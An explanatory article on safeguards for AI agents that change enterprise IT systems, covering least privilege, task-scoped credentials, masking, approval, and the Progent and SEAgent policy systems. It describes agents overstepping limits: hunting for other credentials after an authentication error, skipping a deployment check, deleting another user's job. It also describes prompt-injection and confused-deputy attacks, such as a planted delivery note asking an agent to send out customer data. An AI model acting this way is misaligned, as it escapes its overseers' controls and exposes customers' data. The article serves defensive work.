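# Least-privilege access, data masking and human approval as safeguards for AI agents that change enterprise IT systems

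## AI agents that change IT systems, and the safeguards proposed for them

An AI agent is a language model that has tools and credentials (keys, tokens or passwords that let it act on a system) and chooses its own steps toward a goal. In company IT departments, agents now restart services, edit configurations, query databases and change cloud accounts. Four commonly proposed safeguards are role-based access control, least privilege, masking of sensitive data, and approval before high-risk actions. All four come from ideas that computer security specialists developed between the 1970s and the 1990s for human users and ordinary programs.

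### How an agent acts on a system

A language model only produces text. The harness, the software around the model, turns that text into action. It gives the model its context and carries out the model's tool calls, which are requests to run a command, a query or a function of another program with stated arguments. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), a news report on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes the harness as a loop that takes input from a user and has the model generate either tool calls or a reply. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines agents as models that act for people by repeatedly calling tools in a loop.

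In each pass through the loop, the harness sends the model the task, a description of the available tools and a record of everything so far. The model responds with a tool call, such as a request to restart a named service. The harness presents a credential to the target system and runs the call. It then adds the system's response, such as log lines, a query result or an error, to the context, and the model proposes its next call. The loop ends when the model replies to the user instead of calling a tool. According to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an agent can make hundreds of tool calls before replying, and the context grows with each one.

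OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security chiefs, recommends that companies keep longer-lived credentials out of the model's context, so that the agent can use a password without the model reading it. Tool results do enter the context, and they often contain text that outsiders wrote. OpenAI also warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from the machine it runs on. If an administrator starts an agent on a laptop under their own login, the agent can do whatever that login allows unless another control stops it.

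### An example: the failing orders service

Suppose a retailer runs two copies of its orders service, one in production that takes real orders and one in a test environment where engineers try out changes. An engineer files a ticket asking for a fix to the test copy, which keeps failing. An agent reads the service's logs, which show errors whenever the service looks up certain customers. It queries the customer database and finds that those customers' records use an address format the service does not expect. It then edits a setting in the service's configuration and restarts it.

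Two of these steps read information and two change something. Suppose also that the company has taken two plausible shortcuts. Its test and production environments share one customer database, and the agent's credential works in both.

### Four ways it can go wrong

The AI company Anthropic keeps an internal log of misbehaviour by its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: an honest mistake, overeager behaviour, prompt injection, and a misaligned model that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic reported that it had not seen misaligned models do this in practice, though it tests every model for misalignment. The list omits the confused deputy, a much older problem in computer security. This problem matters a great deal in IT operations because it can arise even when the model correctly understands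 what its user wants.

In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect. The orders agent might edit a configuration file that looks like part of the test environment but that production also loads, so the new setting reaches real customers. In a similar case that Anthropic adapted from its log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

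An agent can also understand the goal but go further than the person who set it would allow. Suppose the customer database rejects the orders agent's query, and the agent searches the server's files for another credential, finds an administrator's password and tries again. Anthropic recorded an agent making a similar search after an authentication error, when it looked through environment variables and configuration files for other access tokens. In another case, a deployment failed a preliminary check, and the agent reran it with an option that skips the check. Such actions are hard to catch because they look like reasonable problem-solving.

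OpenAI illustrates the same failure with an agent that processes invoices. When a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, the agent tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount may satisfy every payment rule, but a renewal is a new contract, and signing contracts is not part of the agent's job. An employee would probably ask someone, and conventional software would stop because the case falls outside its rules. The agent acts at a program's speed and has some of an employee's freedom to improvise, so the company can infer very little from a valid credential about whether a given action belongs to the task.

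In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a ticket, log, page or file, expecting an agent to read it and obey it as an instruction. For example, a customer of the retailer could enter a delivery note telling any AI system to send the customer table to an outside address. The failing service copies delivery notes into its log, which the orders agent reads.

The weakness comes from the basic way language models work. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs hostile input as a command. Developers can prevent SQL injection because a database engine can keep commands and data strictly apart. A language model has no such separation, since it only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text before it. David C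 therefore expects that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. Christodorescu and colleagues add that agents are useful partly because they follow instructions they find during a task. An agent that has to summarise one issue in a software project may find that it depends on a second issue, and sensibly summarise both. An attack differs from this in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task, but current agents have little reliable information about the origin of what they read.

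A confused deputy is a program that uses its high privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true story" from the computer time-sharing company Tymshare. A compiler there had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics, and the company kept its billing file in the same directory. A user gave the billing file's name as the destination for the compiler's debugging output. The operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records. Hardy attributes the loss to the compiler having two sources of authority, the user's and its own, and no way to state which one it was using for which file.

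Agents recreate this situation easily. A contractor who may file tickets but may not see customer records could ask the orders agent to attach the last hundred orders "for debugging". The agent's credential permits the query, so the contractor gets the records without hidden text or a break-in. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, a guide by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes a similar case with a patching agent that has broad write access to company devices. A malicious insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs, although the request came from outside the privileged IT group. Prompt injection overlaps with this problem, and David C recommends thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" whose designers can reduce the risk and the damage but cannot remove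 the confusion.

### Reach and blast radius

If nobody can guarantee that an agent will avoid these failures, it makes sense to ask how much harm a failure could do. OpenAI offers three measures. An agent's reach, or reachable surface, is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can send things to. Its effective blast radius is the harm it can still do with all enforced controls in place. Its maximum completed effect is the most consequential thing it can finish before someone or something else must make an independent decision.

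The orders agent's reach includes every customer record and the production service, though the ticket requires no change to either. The company could add a policy check, which runs outside the model and allows or refuses each tool call by fixed rules. If the check refuses all changes to production and the agent cannot bypass it, the blast radius shrinks even though the agent's credential is as powerful as before. An instruction to the agent to leave production alone does not shrink the blast radius in the same sense, because nothing enforces the instruction if the model misreads it or an attacker's text overrides it.

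### The four safeguards

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes three kinds of security violation: unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and denial of use, in which legitimate users lose access. For agents in IT operations, the first can be called disclosure, and the other two can be grouped as unwanted change because a bad configuration or a deleted table usually causes an outage too.

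Role-based access control (RBAC) attaches permissions to roles, which an administrator assigns to people or programs. Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, formally described it in *Role-Based Access Controls*. They argued against letting users pass on their access freely when the organisation, not the user, owned the data. In their hospital example, a doctor can prescribe drugs but cannot pass that permission to a nurse, and a pharmacist can dispense drugs but not prescribe them. Their model has three rules. A user must have an active role to do anything, the organisation must have authorised that role for the user, and the role must include the action. If AR(s) is the active role of user or program s, and TA(r) is the set of actions that role r includes, then s can execute action t only if t ∈ TA(AR(s)). Because this condition is necessary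 but not sufficient, tighter limits can be added, and Ferraiolo and Kuhn mention a trainee who holds the supervisor role but can use only part of it. RBAC can restrict both disclosure and unwanted changes, since a role can withhold permission to read as well as to write.

Least privilege means that a role or credential should give a person or program only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. Least privilege also covers both kinds of harm. A company can have RBAC without least privilege. For example, an "IT operations" role that spans test and production is valid under RBAC but gives the orders agent far more access than it needs.

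The hard part of limiting an agent's permissions is knowing what its job is. Ferraiolo and Kuhn assumed that an organisation could identify a user's job first and then work out the minimum permissions for it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed job, only a request in ordinary language that may change from one minute to the next. To comment on an issue in a project tracker, the agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent no longer needs to write there. This is the reason for task-scoped access, in which a system grants permissions for one task and withdraws them when it ends.

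Masking replaces sensitive values with blanks, substitutes or placeholders before the model sees them. Software can turn a placeholder, such as PERSON_1, back into the real value after the model has answered. The orders agent could learn that the lookup fails for PERSON_1 because of the address format without seeing whose address it is. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an early form of this idea, protection based on the content of data, such as a system that gives out statistics about a set of records but no individual record. They noted that a user might still work out the hidden values through statistical tests. Masking protects only against disclosure, so an agent that sees only placeholders can still delete the table they came from.

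Approval means that a reviewer must allow an action before it runs. It derives from the principle that Saltzer and Schroeder call separation of privilege, which holds that a lock needing two keys is safer than a lock needing one because no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Bank safe-deposit boxes work this way. Ferraiolo and Kuhn describe the office version, separation of duties, in which one person initiates a payment and another authorises it. With an agent, the model proposes an action, such as a restart, and the reviewer authorises it. The reviewer may be a person or an automated reviewer, which is a second model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such an automated check.

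Human approval mainly helps prevent unwanted changes. It helps prevent disclosure only if the agent pauses for approval early enough. OpenAI describes an agent that reads customer files and drafts a message to someone outside the company. A reviewer can stop the message, but the agent has already read the files, and their contents may leave by another route that doesn't require approval.

### The joint guidance of May 2026

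Government agencies advise caution about how far companies should rely on such safeguards. On 1 May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries released the guidance that contains the patching example (CISA, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency of the United States, and with the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks into five kinds. Privilege risks come from agents that have too much access, while design and configuration risks come from faults such as a permission check that runs only once, at start-up. Behaviour risks cover unexpected or manipulated actions, structural risks cover failures that spread between connected agents and tools,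 and accountability risks arise when nobody can trace why an agent acted. The agencies want companies to manage these risks within their existing security frameworks and to consider whether a simpler solution would work. Until standards and testing methods mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They advise against giving any agent broad or unrestricted access, and would confine agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The orders agent would only partly stay within that limit, because restarting a test service is low-risk but querying a database of real customers is sensitive.

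## The case for limiting what an agent can reach

OpenAI, Microsoft and the network company Cloudflare, which all sell services for running agents, also put access first, as the agencies do. They advise deciding beforehand what an agent can touch and enforcing that decision outside the model. Such a limit should hold whatever goes wrong inside the model. If the orders agent cannot change production, production stays as it is even if the agent misreads a file name, oversteps its user's wishes, follows instructions in a planted delivery note or pursues a goal of its own.

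OpenAI asks for controls that stay effective when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats every agent as untrusted, so none of its guarantees depends on knowing why an agent made a call. This helps in practice because a careless agent and a hijacked one can send a database the same query for the whole customer table.

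An instruction to the agent cannot replace such a limit because, as Millstone and colleagues argue, the same fallible agent would have to both interpret untrusted text and enforce its own limits. Silverlock makes a similar point in *The Agent Access Model*, Cloudflare's proposal for agent security: "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Training a model to refuse makes failures less likely but does not eliminate them. Christodorescu and colleagues imagine a model-based check that correctly denies unauthorised access 99% of the time, and point out that an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%.

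Access control for employees has also relied on habits that agents lack. According to Millstone and colleagues, a person opens a record and chooses what to take elsewhere, while an agent with the same credential can collect every record it can reach. Silverlock adds that an agent can read a table and send it to an outside address before a data-loss control tuned to human speed has finished sampling. Broad permissions that did little harm when held by employees may therefore do a great deal of harm when given to an agent.

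ASD's ACSC and its partners illustrate the danger with a procurement agent. A company gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker who compromises one low-risk tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access, alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent performed every recorded action. With narrower access, the attacker would have gained much less, though the compromise could still have happened.

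A limit on what an agent can reach stops only actions that fall outside it, and only on routes that pass through the control. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that *Progent*, their system for limiting agents' tool calls, cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs. For example, planted text could still lead the orders agent to choose a bad value for a setting it is allowed to change.

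### From identity to audit record

Enforcing limits on an agent starts with distinguishing it from the person it works for. Microsoft's July 2026 security guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity, with a named human owner and a written statement of what the agent may do and why. Teams often don't decide whether an agent acts as itself, as its user or as a mixture of the two, so after an incident the logs may show which tool ran but not who authorised it. ASD's ACSC and its partners want each agent's identity to be based on its own cryptographic keys. They also want a registry of approved agents, with access denied to any agent or key not listed there.

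An agent's identity should permit very little by itself. An agent needs some credential before it can ask for others, and Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that this starting credential could become a universal key. They propose using it only to prove which program is running. The system would grant authority to act after evaluating the user, the policy and the requested call.

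In Silverlock, when someone gives the agent work, the system creates a task token, a signed record that ties the task to the running agent and to the person who asked for it. The permissions come from a template that someone approved earlier for that type of task. For each task, the agent can take at most the actions that are in the template, that both the requester and the agent service are allowed to perform, and that the owners of the data and systems permit.

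This intersection addresses the confused deputy problem. The contractor who asks the orders agent for a hundred customer orders has no right to see them, so U excludes the query and the agent cannot run it on the contractor's behalf. The intersection is harder to apply at help desks, because employees often file tickets for tasks they cannot do themselves. For those tasks, someone else must supply the authority, such as a manager who has approved that type of repair in advance.

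Next, the harness exchanges the task token for a short-lived credential that works for one resource and one kind of action. The OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange standard defines this exchange. Another standard, DPoP, ties the new credential to a secret key that the harness holds, so a thief who copies the credential from a log cannot use it without the key. Silverlock notes that the DPoP proof covers the web address and the type of request, but not the body of the request or the tool's arguments. The harness therefore has to finalize the complete request, check it, and send exactly what it checked.

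Older kinds of credential offer much less protection. According to Surapani and colleagues, anyone who has an ordinary API key can use it, and the receiving system cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one. An OAuth permission such as "send email" is better, but it does not record which recipients or task the user had in mind. Proof of possession of a key shows that the right program made the call, but not whether the call serves the task.

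The remaining option is to check policy on every call. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend having one central point decide each request, issuing credentials for high-impact actions only when needed, and barring agents from changing their own privileges. They describe a customer-support agent that keeps relying on permissions checked at start-up. After an attacker compromises its scheduling component, the old "allow" decisions still give access to sensitive account functions. Microsoft wants every downstream system to repeat the check, because any system that relies on an earlier one to have done it becomes the weakest point.

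Cloudflare's design enforces limits at the harness, which can distinguish a read from a deletion, and at the network, which can block connections made without a tool. The check also depends on what the task has already accessed. In Silverlock's example, a finance agent collects a settlement report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary to colleagues. At the start, the agent is also allowed to contact the processor's support desk. Once the processor returns the confidential report, the harness withholds it from the agent until every enforcement point has closed the routes to the processor and its support desk. When the agent later reads a planted ledger note that contains an instruction to attach the account history to a support case, the harness blocks the action. The agent can regain the lost permission only in a new task.

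If something goes wrong, responders have to stop the agent and withdraw its authority, which OpenAI stresses are separate operations. Ending a task may leave another service with a valid token, and cancelling a credential does not stop work already under way. Short token lifetimes help because any token that responders overlook will soon expire.

The last piece is an audit record that connects the requester, the agent, the task, the action and its effect. The enforcement points have to produce this record, because an attacker who can influence what the model does can also influence its account of what it did. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, propose recording each action's arguments, approval, permissions and time, together with the sources of the text that led to it. Each entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the one before, so later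 edits and deletions can be detected. Current practice falls well short of this, as they cite a study of existing agent logs in which approvals were rare and timestamps absent. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend running agents where they cannot write to the logs, which would have protected the firewall logs in their patching example.

### Five levels at which privilege can be narrowed

The coarsest measure is to limit the tools an agent can see. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend having an agent write its plan before it reads any outside data, then giving it only the tool each step needs. An agent adding up a bill then has a calculator but no way to send email, so text planted in the bill cannot make it send any. Millstone and colleagues point out that if an agent can still call a tool, the call itself needs a check,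 whether or not the tool appears in the agent's list. OpenAI warns that a connection that only reads data today may gain a write function in its next update, and advises blocking new functions until their owner has reviewed them.

A company can set a finer limit on individual calls. The orders agent may need a restart function during a repair but have no reason to use it while still reading logs. The company can also let the agent search tickets but not close them, even though one ticketing tool does both.

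A tool's arguments matter even more in IT operations, where the same command can be harmless or disastrous depending on its target. The commands to restart the orders service in test and in production may differ by a single word. Shah and Kathrotia report an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools an agent could use, but none checked argument values by default.

Safeguards can also limit the data that tools return to an agent. Millstone and colleagues, who work at the data company Redpanda, describe a proxy, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and relays each exchange. It translates a call into a defined action on a defined resource, then allows it, denies it or holds it for an outside decision. It can narrow the query or cap the number of records before passing on an allowed call. It then drops forbidden records from the response, removes or masks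 fields, and passes the rest to the model. An agent summarising one engineering project thus receives that project's issues even if the credential behind the proxy can read many others. A count of results or an error message may still reveal something about what the proxy removed.

The remaining level is delegation, where an agent hands part of its work to sub-agents. Each sub-agent should receive only a subset of the agent's permissions. For example, a sub-agent that summarises documents does not need permission to edit them. Surapani and colleagues describe credentials called macaroons, to which any holder can add restrictions, such as a time limit or a single permitted recipient, before passing them on. They also describe a failure in which the main agent passes on only part of the user's request and the sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the program but not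 the user. The receiving system can no longer determine whose authority is being used, so the protection against confused deputies fails.

### Why fixed roles fit agents badly

Role-based access control assumes that a job stays much the same from day to day. Microsoft describes a typical case in which a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its work seems to involve only reading. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, so someone grants write access more widely than intended, and nobody revisits the decision. Roles that look reasonable individually can also be risky together. An agent that can reach email, files, tickets and source code can connect information across all of them, although nobody approved that combination.

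A role also doesn't account for the circumstances of a request. A rule that lets IT operators restart services is sensible for a person who knows which service is broken. To give an agent the same permission safely, a company would need a separate role for each service, environment and type of repair, and would have to keep switching the agent between them.

Attribute-based access control replaces the fixed list with a rule. The system checks the rule against attributes of the requester, the action, the resource and the environment. For example, a rule might let an agent restart a service if an open ticket names that service and the service runs in test. The same rule can cover the next ticket, even if it names a different service.

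Task-scoped access also limits when an agent can use its permissions. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend limiting permissions to specific resources, operations and periods, and withdrawing extra rights as soon as a sub-task finishes. The agent's identity can stay the same for months while its permissions change by the minute. Microsoft suggests giving the agent a minimal role by default, temporarily granting more access when the work requires it, and returning to the minimal role automatically.

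Roles are still useful in this arrangement. In Del Rosario and colleagues' view, roles determine what class of actions an agent should ever be able to perform, and task scope then determines what it may do at a given moment. Microsoft suggests building roles around small units of work, such as drafting a ticket, and using different roles for gathering evidence and making repairs.

### How Progent and SEAgent work

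Progent checks every tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids its use, and sets conditions on the arguments. Progent tests the "forbid" rules before the "allow" rules and blocks any call that no rule covers. A blocked call can end the run, go to the user for a decision, or return an error message that lets the agent try something else. The check uses no language model, so the same call under the same rules always gets the same result.

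A language model helps write the rules. It drafts an initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. The model may propose changes as the agent learns more. Planted text could cause the model to add a permission, so Shi and colleagues require proposed changes to pass a fixed test before they are adopted.

Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing P refuses. Progent adopts narrowings automatically. Every other change is an expansion and requires approval. The sets may be too large to list, since an argument can be any number or piece of text, so Progent translates both policies into logical formulas. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether such formulas can be satisfied, then searches for a call that P′ allows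 and P refuses. If there is none, the change is a narrowing. The set of permitted calls therefore cannot grow without approval, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

The property depends on how a company handles expansions. Progent can refuse them all, send them to a person, or accept them all automatically, which gives up the guarantee. An organisation can also set permanent rules that apply before those for the task. Shi and colleagues state that a task policy can then never allow more than the organisation's own rules do. But if those rules do not mention a call, their algorithm leaves the decision to the task policy, which may allow it, so only explicit bans are certain to hold. The proxy of Millstone and colleagues is stricter, because a call can proceed only if the data owner's policy permits it, and the individual agent's policy can only remove permissions.

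Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, start from a different weakness, which is that a check on a single call cannot show where the request originated. In their demonstration, a user installs a web-search agent from an outside source, and its hidden instructions make it ask a trusted smart-lock agent to unlock the front door. The lock agent is allowed to use its unlock tool, so the final call looks legitimate.

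Their system, SEAgent, keeps a graph of each round of work. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and the arrows are flows of information between them. Administrators label the nodes. A tool's labels include whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive its action is, and whether its output comes from a trusted source. Policies forbid certain paths through the graph. One policy blocks any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity, however many trusted agents lie in between, and this stops the unlocking. Ji and colleagues call this mandatory access control, which means that a central authority sets the rules and programs cannot change them. Policies can also make SEAgent prompt the user, who can choose to allow a pattern permanently, so a careless answer can create a lasting exception.

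The main difference between the two systems is that Progent refuses a call when no rule applies, while SEAgent allows it. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when hostile text prompts them to, which excludes the honest mistakes and overeager behaviour in Anthropic's log. If the orders agent decided by itself to delete some old tables, SEAgent would allow the deletion unless a path rule matched, while Progent would block it unless someone had given permission. Refusing by default is the safer starting point for IT operations, where a well-meant command can do as much damage as an attack, and path rules are a useful addition.

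### A policy for the orders agent

The following policy covers the ticket about the failing test copy of the orders service. It uses Progent's approach in simplified notation, where "ask" marks calls that go to a person.

```
task      repair the test copy of the orders service
for       the engineer who filed the ticket
expires   60 minutes after the start

forbid    any tool          if environment = "production"
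allow     read_logs         if service = "orders" and environment = "test"
allow     query_customers   if fields ⊆ {record_id, address_format}
                            and rows ≤ 20
allow     restart_service   if service = "orders" and environment = "test"
ask       edit_config       if file = "orders-test.yaml"
                            and key = "address_format"
refuse    everything else
```

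Suppose the agent first calls `restart_service(service="orders", environment="test")` to see whether the fault persists. The ban on production does not apply, and the call meets both conditions of the restart rule, so the harness obtains a credential that can restart this one service and runs the command.

The agent then reads the logs, including the planted delivery note, and calls `query_customers(fields="all", rows=50000)`. The policy allows customer queries, but this one exceeds the limits on fields and rows, so the policy's last line applies and the harness refuses it. The error message lists the conditions that failed, so an agent that is still working on the ticket can send a narrower query. The ban on production doesn't apply, because test and production share one customer database and the query specifies no environment. Only the limits on fields and rows protect the customers here,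 and splitting the database would protect them better.

Finally, the agent calls `edit_config(file="orders-test.yaml", key="address_format", value="international")`. This matches the "ask" rule, so the harness holds the call and shows an engineer the file, the setting and the proposed value. The call needs approval because production may load the same file, and a rule can match the file name but can't identify every program that reads the file. Once the company has confirmed that production does not use the file, it can change the rule from "ask" to "allow".

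SEAgent would treat the same job differently. Customers write some of the text in the log, so an administrator might label the log reader an external, untrusted source. One of SEAgent's sample policies denies any path from such a source to a write or execute tool of moderate or high sensitivity. If the restart and the configuration edit carry those labels, SEAgent would block the repair once the agent had read the log. If the administrator labels the log as internal instead, SEAgent would allow the repair, but it might also allow an action suggested by the planted note.

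### Who writes the policy, and from what

Whoever wrote this policy had to know which fields the diagnosis requires, how many rows are enough, and that the configuration file might be shared, none of which is in the ticket. Needing such knowledge is the main difficulty with limiting agents by task. Christodorescu and colleagues note that a phone app has a developer who can list the permissions it needs and code that others can inspect. For an agent, someone or something has to predict the permissions from the request.

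A request such as "triage these tickets" states a goal but not the limits on how an agent may pursue it. Surapani and colleagues conclude that there is still no dependable way to turn a request into limits that a machine can enforce, although token formats are no longer the problem. Ji and colleagues face the same obstacle. Their formal definition counts any action outside the minimal set for a task as privilege escalation, but they concede that this set is usually not known in advance.

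An access policy that is too tight stops useful work, and one that is too loose weakens the protection. Silverlock notes that people who write policies may grant too much access to avoid support tickets. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises the problem of policy errors in Progent, whose firm guarantees depend on policies that people write by hand and often get wrong. Having a model write the policies brings back some of the original risk, because hostile text in a tool's output may lead the model to relax the rules.

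One reply, from Cloudflare, is to write policies for types of task, so a company that runs the same repair a thousand times needs only one template. Activity records then show where the template fits badly. If successful runs never use a permission, the system proposes removing it, and if tasks keep failing when a permission is refused, it may propose adding it. A person decides whether to accept each proposal, and any change applies only to future tasks. Silverlock cautions that the records are limited evidence, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and a permission that nobody has used may be there for a rare emergency.

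Shi and colleagues reply that people need to review only expansions, which made up 6% of policy updates in their tests. The solver can reliably detect that a policy has expanded, but it can't determine whether the expansion is justified or whether the initial policy was right. An ambiguous request can therefore produce an overly broad policy that passes every later check.

Another reply is to divide the work. In Millstone and colleagues' scheme, the people responsible for a database set the maximum that any agent may do with it, and the team that builds an agent narrows this further for its own purpose. The database's owners do not have to foresee every task, and a mistake by the builders cannot expose more than the owners allowed. Software can check these policies for rules that conflict or have no effect, but it cannot determine what the organisation meant, and Millstone and colleagues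 leave a human to choose the right maximum.

SEAgent uses a few general rules about labels instead of a separate policy for each task. A model proposes the labels and people correct them. Choosing labels still takes judgement, as the log reader example showed, but companies acquire new tools less often than they start new tasks. The labels are also fixed, so a log that is usually trustworthy keeps its label even when an attacker writes to it.

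These replies make the problem manageable for work that repeats, though none produces a minimal policy for an arbitrary request. Restarting a known service, extending a disk or rotating a certificate has predictable steps, and an experienced administrator could write a tight template for each. An open-ended investigation of an outage is much harder because the agent discovers what it needs as it works. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, clearing the agent's context and predicting new permissions when a user changes the task halfway is secure, but it discards what the agent has learned. They consider how to adjust a policy safely while untrusted text remains in the context an open research problem. A reasonable compromise for investigations would be to grant fairly wide access to non-sensitive diagnostic data and require a new task for each repair.

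### Agents that fit these designs poorly

All of these systems work best when a call has a meaningful name and clear arguments. An agent that operates a screen produces only clicks and keystrokes. A click at a given position might open a menu or delete a server, depending on what the screen shows, so a rule based on position alone cannot separate safe clicks from harmful ones. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot handle such agents, and suggest that future work might use policies that confine clicks to a region of the screen.

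Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system for agents that use a web browser, which checks the messages the browser sends to the website instead of the agent's clicks. A rule can then identify a request to delete a record, whatever the agent clicked to send it. The method relies on information from the website's developers about what each message does, and it does not cover the many older administration programs that run outside a browser. Shah and Kathrotia suggest matching the position of a click with the operating system's own description of the window, or treating the whole screen as untrusted. A company that has the choice would do better to give its agent a tool with named functions than control of a mouse.

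Agents with a command line, which are common in IT operations, raise a similar problem. The command line is one tool with one argument, but that argument can be an entire program. A rule that searches the text for dangerous commands is easy to evade, since the same deletion can be written in many ways or hidden in a script. OpenAI warns that a command line combined with unrestricted network access can bypass higher-level controls. The machine and network around such an agent therefore have to limit it, through an account with few rights, a restricted set of files and a short list of reachable addresses. Progent's proxy version has a related gap, because it does not cover tools built into the agent.

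Shared agents pose another difficulty, because the limit on what an agent can reach for a task depends on who asked, and an agent in a team's chat channel works for several people at once. In Silverlock's example, Alice is allowed to see revenue data but Bob isn't. The agent summarises a discussion using a source that only Alice can open, and then Bob asks it a question. Answering from what it has read would leak the data, but limiting it to what both are allowed to see would make it less useful to Alice. Cloudflare's model requires one fixed authority for each task, and Silverlock does not claim that anyone can yet build a complete solution for agents that serve several people with different rights.

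## The case for masking the data an agent sees

Access limits determine which records an agent can open, but a record usually contains more than the task requires. For example, an agent investigating why an order service fails has to read error messages that name customers, even though it doesn't need the names. Masking removes the names and leaves the rest of the message readable.

Masking protects data because a model cannot leak a value it never received, whether it makes a mistake, oversteps its task or follows planted instructions. If someone plants an instruction in a delivery note telling the orders agent to send customer details to an outside address, a model that has seen only placeholders has no real details to send. Prevention is especially important because, as OpenAI points out, disclosure cannot always be undone, whereas an administrator can restore a configuration file from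 a backup.

Without masking, a company has to trust the model not to disclose sensitive data. LeadDev's *Frontier AI models haemorrhage sensitive data* (2026), an article for engineering managers, reports violation rates of up to 51% for leading models working as enterprise agents. LeadDev says this happens because the models cannot separate useful data from data that is inappropriate in the context. Even a much lower rate would be unacceptable for customer records.

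Masking values before sending them also limits what model providers and other suppliers can store, so a company depends less on each supplier's terms. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had introduced a 30-day retention policy for business customers of two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published the same day, promised eligible customers that the company would not keep their prompts or the model's responses after processing a request. OpenAI tells developers that some functions may still store data under that arrangement. Dynatrace, which sells IT monitoring software, may also store prompts, answers and the results of its agents' intermediate tool calls.

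### Four places to mask data

A company can first mask data when it copies production data into a test system. ServiceNow, whose software many IT departments use to handle tickets, explains that developers want realistic data but that real customer records in a test system are a security risk. It sells a feature that masks personal details such as addresses when ServiceNow customers clone a production system. If the retailer had given its test environment a masked copy of the customer database, the orders agent could have worked on the ticket without accessing a real customer's record. The copy would have to keep the unusual address formats, or the fault would not appear in the test environment.

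Masking at query time changes what each role gets back without altering the database. A support manager might see a full phone number while an agent sees only asterisks. hoop.dev, which sells such a tool, describes intercepting queries as they run and replacing sensitive values before the results leave the company's environment. ServiceNow can do something similar with encryption. According to its *Data protection*, an agent can read an encrypted field only if it has the right permission. These methods suit columns with a known meaning, such as "email", but are much less useful for log messages, where a name can appear anywhere in the text.

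Redaction permanently deletes values from text, either before the text goes to a model or before software writes it to a log. Logs need separate attention because they hold another copy of whatever the agent read. *Viewing audit logs*, from the automation company UiPath, describes records that show agents' inputs and outputs and stay viewable for 60 days. Skyflow, a data-privacy vendor, argues that the more responsibly a company monitors its agents, the more copies of customer data its staff see. It recommends replacing sensitive values as each record is made and revealing the real ones only for a suitable role, purpose and case.

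Reversible placeholders are the most useful kind for an agent that has to act on a particular customer's record, because its calls can still reach that record.

| Kind of masking | Where it acts | What happens to the real value |
|---|---|---|
| Masked copy | Between production and a test system | Stays in production, absent from the copy |
| Masking at query time | Between a database and whoever queries it | Stays in the database, visible to some roles |
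| Redaction | On text going to a model or a log | Gone from that text permanently |
| Reversible placeholders | Around each model call | Kept in a mapping and restored afterwards |

Leaving data out is safer than any of these. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "data minimizer" that gives a short-lived agent only the facts its task needs and may ask the user to justify any further data. The policy for the orders agent already does this by letting database queries return only a record number and an address format. Masking is more important for the log, because the agent needs the message, which is free text that a policy cannot trim field by field.

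### How ServiceNow and UiPath mask a prompt

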